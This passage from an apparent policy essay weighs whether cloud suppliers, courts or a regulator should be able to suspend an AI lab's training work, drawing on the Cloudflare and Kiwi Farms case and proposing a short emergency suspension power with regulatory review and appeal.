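Suppliers that compete with a lab also have commercial motives for cutting it off. Cloudflare acted alone against Kiwi Farms because, it said, no legal process was quick enough for emergencies. A lab cut off by mistake would have much the same problem and could lose months before a court heard its case.

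A court or regulator could control an AI lab much more easily than a forum like Kiwi Farms. Vu and colleagues doubt that court orders against individual providers can shut down a scattered online community unless the authorities also stop the people who run it. A lab has known directors, offices and bank accounts, so a public body could order it to stop a training run on every cloud at once, which no single supplier can do.

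A sensible division of authority would give suppliers only a short emergency power. A cloud company could suspend the dangerous work for, say, seven days if it believed serious harm was imminent, and would have to tell a regulator immediately. The regulator would then have to confirm, narrow or end the suspension after hearing from the lab and at least some of the affected customers. Outside emergencies, the supplier would be limited to its contractual rights and to deciding whether to sell the lab more machines.

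The regulator would need experts who can judge a model in a week, and it could come under the same political pressure as the suppliers. Berger also warns that governments may impose hasty limits on private companies. The regulator's decisions should therefore be public, except for details that would help attackers, and the lab should be able to appeal to a court. Until the regulator exists, a cloud company can get part of the benefit by agreeing with the lab in advance on an outside expert to review any suspension within a few days.
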